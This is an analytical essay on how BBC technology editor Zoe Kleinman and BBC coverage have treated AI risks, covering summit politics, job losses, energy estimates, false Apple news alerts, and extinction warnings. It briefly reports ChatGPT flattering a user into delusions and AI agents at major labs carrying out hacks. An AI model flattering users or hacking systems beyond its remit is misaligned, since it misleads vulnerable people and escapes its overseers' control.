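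About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British explanation became more detailed between two versions of the BBC's coverage, which has no byline. In the earlier version, which Kenya's The Star republished as *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025), Downing Street said only that it signed things that were in the national interest. In the later version, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street also denied that it was following the Americans.

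The Law Gazette accepted the explanation and concluded that the two countries had refused for opposite reasons. Britain thought the statement too vague, while JD Vance, the American vice-president, had come to Paris to attack excessive regulation. John Tasioulas was more sceptical, and in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* he attributed the refusal partly to "strategic alignment with the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

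Tasioulas's reading seems closer to the truth. A lack of practical detail does not seem reason enough for Britain to refuse, since it had signed its own Bletchley Declaration, which Kleinman had criticised for much the same thing. The government's concern about security may still have been genuine, since in the same month it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. British policy had moved towards growth, but the government kept its testing body and focused it more on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

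The earlier BBC version ends with an analysis from Paris, also unsigned. Its writer described dignitaries sitting "increasingly stone-faced" through Vance's speech and saw this as a sign of "just how fragmented the global community is growing". The writer joked that America's focus was "drill, baby, drill", and said safety was still a large part of the conversation in Britain and Europe, even though the article reported that Britain had just refused to sign.

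Kleinman gave her own account of the Paris summit a year later, in an article that ThePrint credits to her, written for the Delhi summit of February 2026. She recalled Vance's "blistering speech", in which he had called America's place at the top "non-negotiable". She suspected there might be "a more humble vibe" in Delhi. India had helped to build the foundations of AI, and she thought AI meant more to the country than just technology.

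She was partly right. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" in Delhi away from theoretical hazards and towards spreading AI's benefits around the world, with India presenting itself as a counterweight to America and China. But the Americans were no humbler. They rejected global governance at the summit.

The risk of losing control of AI became central to British policy again in November 2026, when Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, called for humans to keep control of it. Britain's AI bill was still delayed.

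## Extinction warnings and present-day harms in her work

On the Infosys Knowledge Institute podcast released in February 2024, Kleinman gave her fullest account of how she ranks the dangers of AI. She thought "the enormous impact on the jobs market" was a more immediate threat than the "killer robot scenario". She called that scenario "a possibility" and didn't think anyone should rule it out, but said that for now she would be more worried about being unable to feed her children the following week.

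Bevan ended by asking whether AI would kill us all. Kleinman answered "I hope not" and concluded that "if anything's going to destroy us, it's probably ourselves". She said technology is only as good as the people using it, and that if people chose to misuse AI and succeeded, the result would probably be "quite catastrophic". As an example of human unpredictability, she cited OpenAI, which had recently ousted Sam Altman and then taken him back. She said this "completely human drama" had nothing to do with the technology.

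### Why she put jobs first

Part of her reasoning was that job losses were "already happening", while the extreme scenarios were only possibilities. Putting present harms first makes sense for a household, and for a reporter whose audience wants to know what AI means for them. It works less well for governments, because some precautions take years. If a danger is ten years away and researchers need ten years to learn how to prevent it, they have to start now, before it has hurt anyone.

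She also compared AI to social media, which she called "the last big tech revolution". She said people hadn't realised how powerful social media was or how many problems it would cause, and she hoped they would be "a lot more mindful" this time. She feared that a few rich American companies would again end up with "all the power", partly because AI costs so much to build. The comparison supports her concern about everyday harm, since social media did its damage through ordinary use. It is also a reason to take extreme risks seriously, because if governments acted too late on social media by waiting for obvious damage, they could make the same mistake with a danger that gives little warning.

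Her remark that we would probably destroy ourselves fits misuse well but loss of control less well, because there a machine does something nobody wanted. If the remark also covers loss of control because people built the machine, then it covers any AI disaster and doesn't help anyone decide which one to prevent first.

### The extinction statement and Hendrycks's reply

The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, published without a byline in May 2023, covers the statement that Hinton and Bengio had signed. The one-sentence statement called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported it.

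The BBC also quoted critics. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had said that existing AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for such disasters and that the fears had distracted people from near-term harms. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI worried more about unfair automated decisions that people can neither understand nor contest. Kleinman raised much the same problem at Chatham House five months later.

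Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, replied that nobody should view present concerns and future risks "antagonistically", because work on some of today's problems could help with many of tomorrow's. The centre's own list of disasters supports him, since besides AI weapons it includes misinformation that destabilises society and the concentration of power in fewer hands, which Kleinman feared too. The British government's list of threats before the Bletchley Park summit was similarly mixed. It ranged from bioterrorism to the spread of deepfake images of child sexual abuse, according to the BBC's preview.

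Hendrycks was right about much technical research. Solving the reliability problem that Bengio described at Chatham House would reduce both everyday errors and the risk of losing control. But it wouldn't help with job losses, the harm that Kleinman put first, because a more reliable system can replace more workers. Ministers and news editors also have limited time, so they have to choose which concern to prioritise even if the two don't conflict in principle.

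### Five copywriters and one

The preview, which Kleinman may have written, supports its claim about jobs with a story about the writer's friend. The friend had worked at a small marketing company that once had five copywriters and now had one, who checked ChatGPT's copy. The writer then mentioned that the Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to speed up benefits claims, but did not say that anyone there had lost a job.

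If the story is accurate, it shows that AI can replace skilled office workers quickly. When ChatGPT was eleven months old, one firm had already cut four of five writing jobs and turned the fifth into a checking job. Economists could look for the same pattern elsewhere.

The story can't show how common the pattern was or what caused it. Reporters hear about dramatic cases, and a friend is unlikely to tell them about a firm that kept all five of its copywriters. A firm that is losing clients may also cut its staff first and then turn to ChatGPT to cope. The writer doesn't name the firm or report what happened to the other four copywriters. Kleinman may well have been right about jobs, but showing an "enormous impact on the jobs market" would take figures on employment, pay or vacancies across many firms, and neither the preview nor the podcast has any.

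### As much electricity as the Netherlands

The preview also cited a study claiming that the computers behind AI could, within four years, use as much energy as a country the size of the Netherlands. The comparison, which Kleinman repeated on the podcast, comes from Alex de Vries, then a PhD candidate at VU Amsterdam. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) estimated that AI servers could use between 85.4 and 134 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2027. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

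He based his estimate on Nvidia's server sales. Nvidia had about 95% of the market for AI servers and expected to deliver 100,000 of them in 2023. A shortage of manufacturing capacity was holding the industry back, but by 2027 Nvidia could be shipping 1.5 million servers. At full load, each draws between 6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts, depending on the model, so 1.5 million would draw between 9.75 and 15.3 gigawatts. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives his range.

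De Vries warned that the real figure could be lower because servers rarely run at full load, and that he had left out cooling, which would raise it. He also counted only Nvidia's machines. He made his comparison with Ireland, for a worst case in which Google answered every search with AI, and didn't mention the Netherlands.

Dutch electricity use falls within his range, so the comparison is fair for electricity. But the preview used the word "energy", which also includes fuel for cars, boilers and factories. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy a typical rich country uses, so the preview, read literally, exaggerated the estimate several times over. Kleinman correctly said "electricity" on the podcast. She joked, "If in doubt, compare it with the Netherlands", after Bevan pointed out that people had made the same comparison about Bitcoin.

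The preview also left out how uncertain the estimate was. The Financial Gazette's *Warning AI industry could use as much energy as the Netherlands*, apparently a reprint of the BBC's news report on the study, has the same mistake in its headline. But it adds that many experts, including de Vries, considered such research speculative because technology companies disclose too little data. Kleinman did give a similar caveat on the podcast.

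Two years later, the same researcher, by then called Alex de Vries-Gao, published a new estimate in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), based on the number of AI chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package. FlowingData (2025), a statistics blog, quotes his result that AI hardware could use 46 to 82 TWh over 2025 even without any new production that year, about as much as Switzerland, Austria or Finland. VU Amsterdam's *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025) repeats the earlier comparison with the Netherlands, equating the top of this range, 9.4 gigawatts, with the country's whole electricity consumption. It adds that demand could reach 23 gigawatts as chip production doubled. Over a full year that would be about 200 TWh, well above his earlier forecast for 2027, which Kleinman cited.

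*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, puts electricity use by all the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025. The agency expects this to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. It gives no separate total for AI, but consumption at AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025. De Vries's worst case for Google, about 29 TWh a year, now looks too high. The agency calculates that simple AI answers to every conventional internet search in the world would now take less than 4 TWh. Videos and AI agents push demand up because they can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per request.

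### False news alerts and chatbot delusions

The BBC has covered several harms in more detail than the preview covered job losses. Two of its best-documented articles on them are unsigned.

The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, from January 2025, covers errors made by an iPhone feature that combines several notifications into one short alert. In December, an alert under the BBC's name falsely announced that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC's notification had been about an angry outburst outside court. Other false alerts said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before it began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

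The BBC complained in December, but Apple didn't respond until 6 January. It then promised an update to label AI summaries, and pointed out that the feature was optional and still in testing. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". Later that month Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that its latest test software made the summaries temporarily unavailable for news and entertainment apps.

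The BBC had an interest in the story because it was reporting on its own complaint, but its evidence was strong. It could print the false alert beside the true one, and it showed that similar errors had affected the New York Times. The alerts themselves did limited damage, but they mattered because readers had no reason to doubt a notification that appeared to come from the BBC.

The BBC's *Microsoft boss troubled by rise in reports of 'AI psychosis'*, published in August 2025, covered a more serious harm with a less certain cause. Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, had warned about "AI psychosis", an informal term, not a diagnosis, for people relying on chatbots and becoming convinced that something imaginary is real. Suleyman saw "zero evidence" that AI was conscious, but feared that people would treat it as conscious anyway and wanted companies to stop encouraging the idea.

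The main case is that of Hugh, a Scottish man who asked ChatGPT for help after what he felt was a wrongful dismissal. At first it gave him practical advice, such as getting character references. As he told it more, it predicted a large payout, and eventually a book and a film that would earn him more than £5 million. "It never pushed back on anything I was saying", he told the BBC. ChatGPT also suggested that he talk to Citizens Advice, but he cancelled the appointment because he thought he already had everything he needed. He later had a full breakdown.

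Hugh had other mental health problems and doesn't blame AI, so his case can't show that ChatGPT caused the breakdown. It shows how a chatbot can reinforce a false belief by repeatedly agreeing with the user. Kleinman wrote that chatbots are "programmed to" validate what users tell them, which is not quite right. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The flattery is mostly a side effect that developers have tried to reduce. It is also a good example for Hendrycks, because a system that learns to please its users instead of helping them is a small, present-day case of AI not doing what its makers intended.

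Other people had contacted the writer with similar stories, including a woman who was certain that ChatGPT had fallen in love with her alone. The article has no figures on how often this happens. Andrew McStay of Bangor University had surveyed just over 2,000 people, but about their attitudes, finding for instance that 57% thought it strongly inappropriate for AI to identify as a real person if asked. He made a better point when he said that a small percentage of a massive number of users can still be an unacceptable number. If 500 million people use chatbots and one in 10,000 comes to serious harm, that is 50,000 people. The BBC contacted OpenAI for comment, but the article includes no reply.

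Kleinman may have written this article. It is in the first person, and the writer says ChatGPT suggested their name when Hugh wanted to talk to a journalist. As the BBC's technology editor, Kleinman would be an obvious suggestion, but so would several of her colleagues.

### The billionaires' bunkers

Her authorship is clearer for the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, published in October 2025. The copy on the BBC's feed server has no byline, but the American news site AlterNet names her as the author. AlterNet also says she argued that, without strong guardrails, competition may override caution. The BBC text contains no such argument, only a note that President Trump had revoked part of an American order on safety testing and called it a barrier to innovation.

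Kleinman began with the underground shelter that Meta head Mark Zuckerberg is building in Hawaii. She then turned to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly told colleagues in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. She defined AGI as the point at which machines match human intelligence, which is much closer to the usual meaning than the definition in her 2023 article with Vallance.

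The bunkers are weak evidence about AI. Zuckerberg reportedly started work on his property in 2014, long before ChatGPT, and denies that it has a doomsday bunker. A shelter might help in a war or pandemic, but it would be of little use against a machine capable of killing everyone. Sutskever's remark is more relevant, though Kleinman noted it was unclear who he meant by "we".

She raised the extreme risks briefly, asking whether terrorists could hijack the technology, or whether it might decide that humanity is the cause of the world's problems and destroy us. She then quoted Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web, as saying that people must be able to switch off a machine that is smarter than they are.

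Kleinman gave the sceptics more space. Wendy Hall of Southampton University told her that AI was "nowhere near human intelligence", and Kleinman wrote that she could "almost hear the eye-roll" down the phone. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge compared AGI to an "Artificial General Vehicle" that could replace a plane, a car and a walk to the cafeteria. He worried that talk of AGI distracted people from making existing technology more useful. Vince Lynch, who runs an AI company, called the talk "great marketing".

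Near the end, Kleinman wrote that "biologically the human brain still wins", citing its 86 billion neurons and 600 trillion synapses. This is a poor argument because the number of parts doesn't determine what a system can do.

The best anecdote in Kleinman's article fits her view from the podcast. A billionaire's former bodyguard had told her that, if disaster came, the security team's first priority would be to "eliminate" their boss and take the bunker themselves, which she called "a distinctly human flaw" in the plan. She was still more interested in what people might do to one another than in what a machine might do to them. But she didn't compare extinction with job losses in the article, so it is only weak evidence on whether her ranking had changed.

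### The warnings of 2026

The risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios explained that people in AI labs can use such a number as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", but most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds of crashing.

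Nairobi Law Monthly, a Kenyan magazine, reprinted the BBC's story about Hubinger, which has no byline. In it, he says the risk from existing models is "low" and that he fears AI that improves itself. The story links his warning to events that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own AI agents. It also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office wouldn't comment on that, and said only that it "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

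In May 2023, the BBC's coverage of the extinction statement included three named critics who thought such fears overblown or misdirected. The 2026 story includes no such critics, and Lawrence appears only to call the report about the withheld model credible. Narayanan's objection that AI was nowhere near capable enough had also become much harder to make, now that companies were admitting that their own systems had carried out hacks.

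Kleinman has no documented view on the hacks or on Hubinger's warning. Other journalists conducted the BBC's best-known interviews about extinction that year, with Hinton and Jack Clark. She may well have discussed the subject on air. The closest evidence is the question about slowing AI down that Hassabis faced in February 2026, which doesn't show her view.

Her podcast ranking is therefore about three years old, and she qualified it at the time with "at this stage". She had put jobs first because those losses were near and already visible. By September 2026, AI agents had carried out real attacks, and a senior safety researcher was talking about extinction within ten years. Judged by how near and visible each danger was, the gap between the two had narrowed, though she might still put jobs first.
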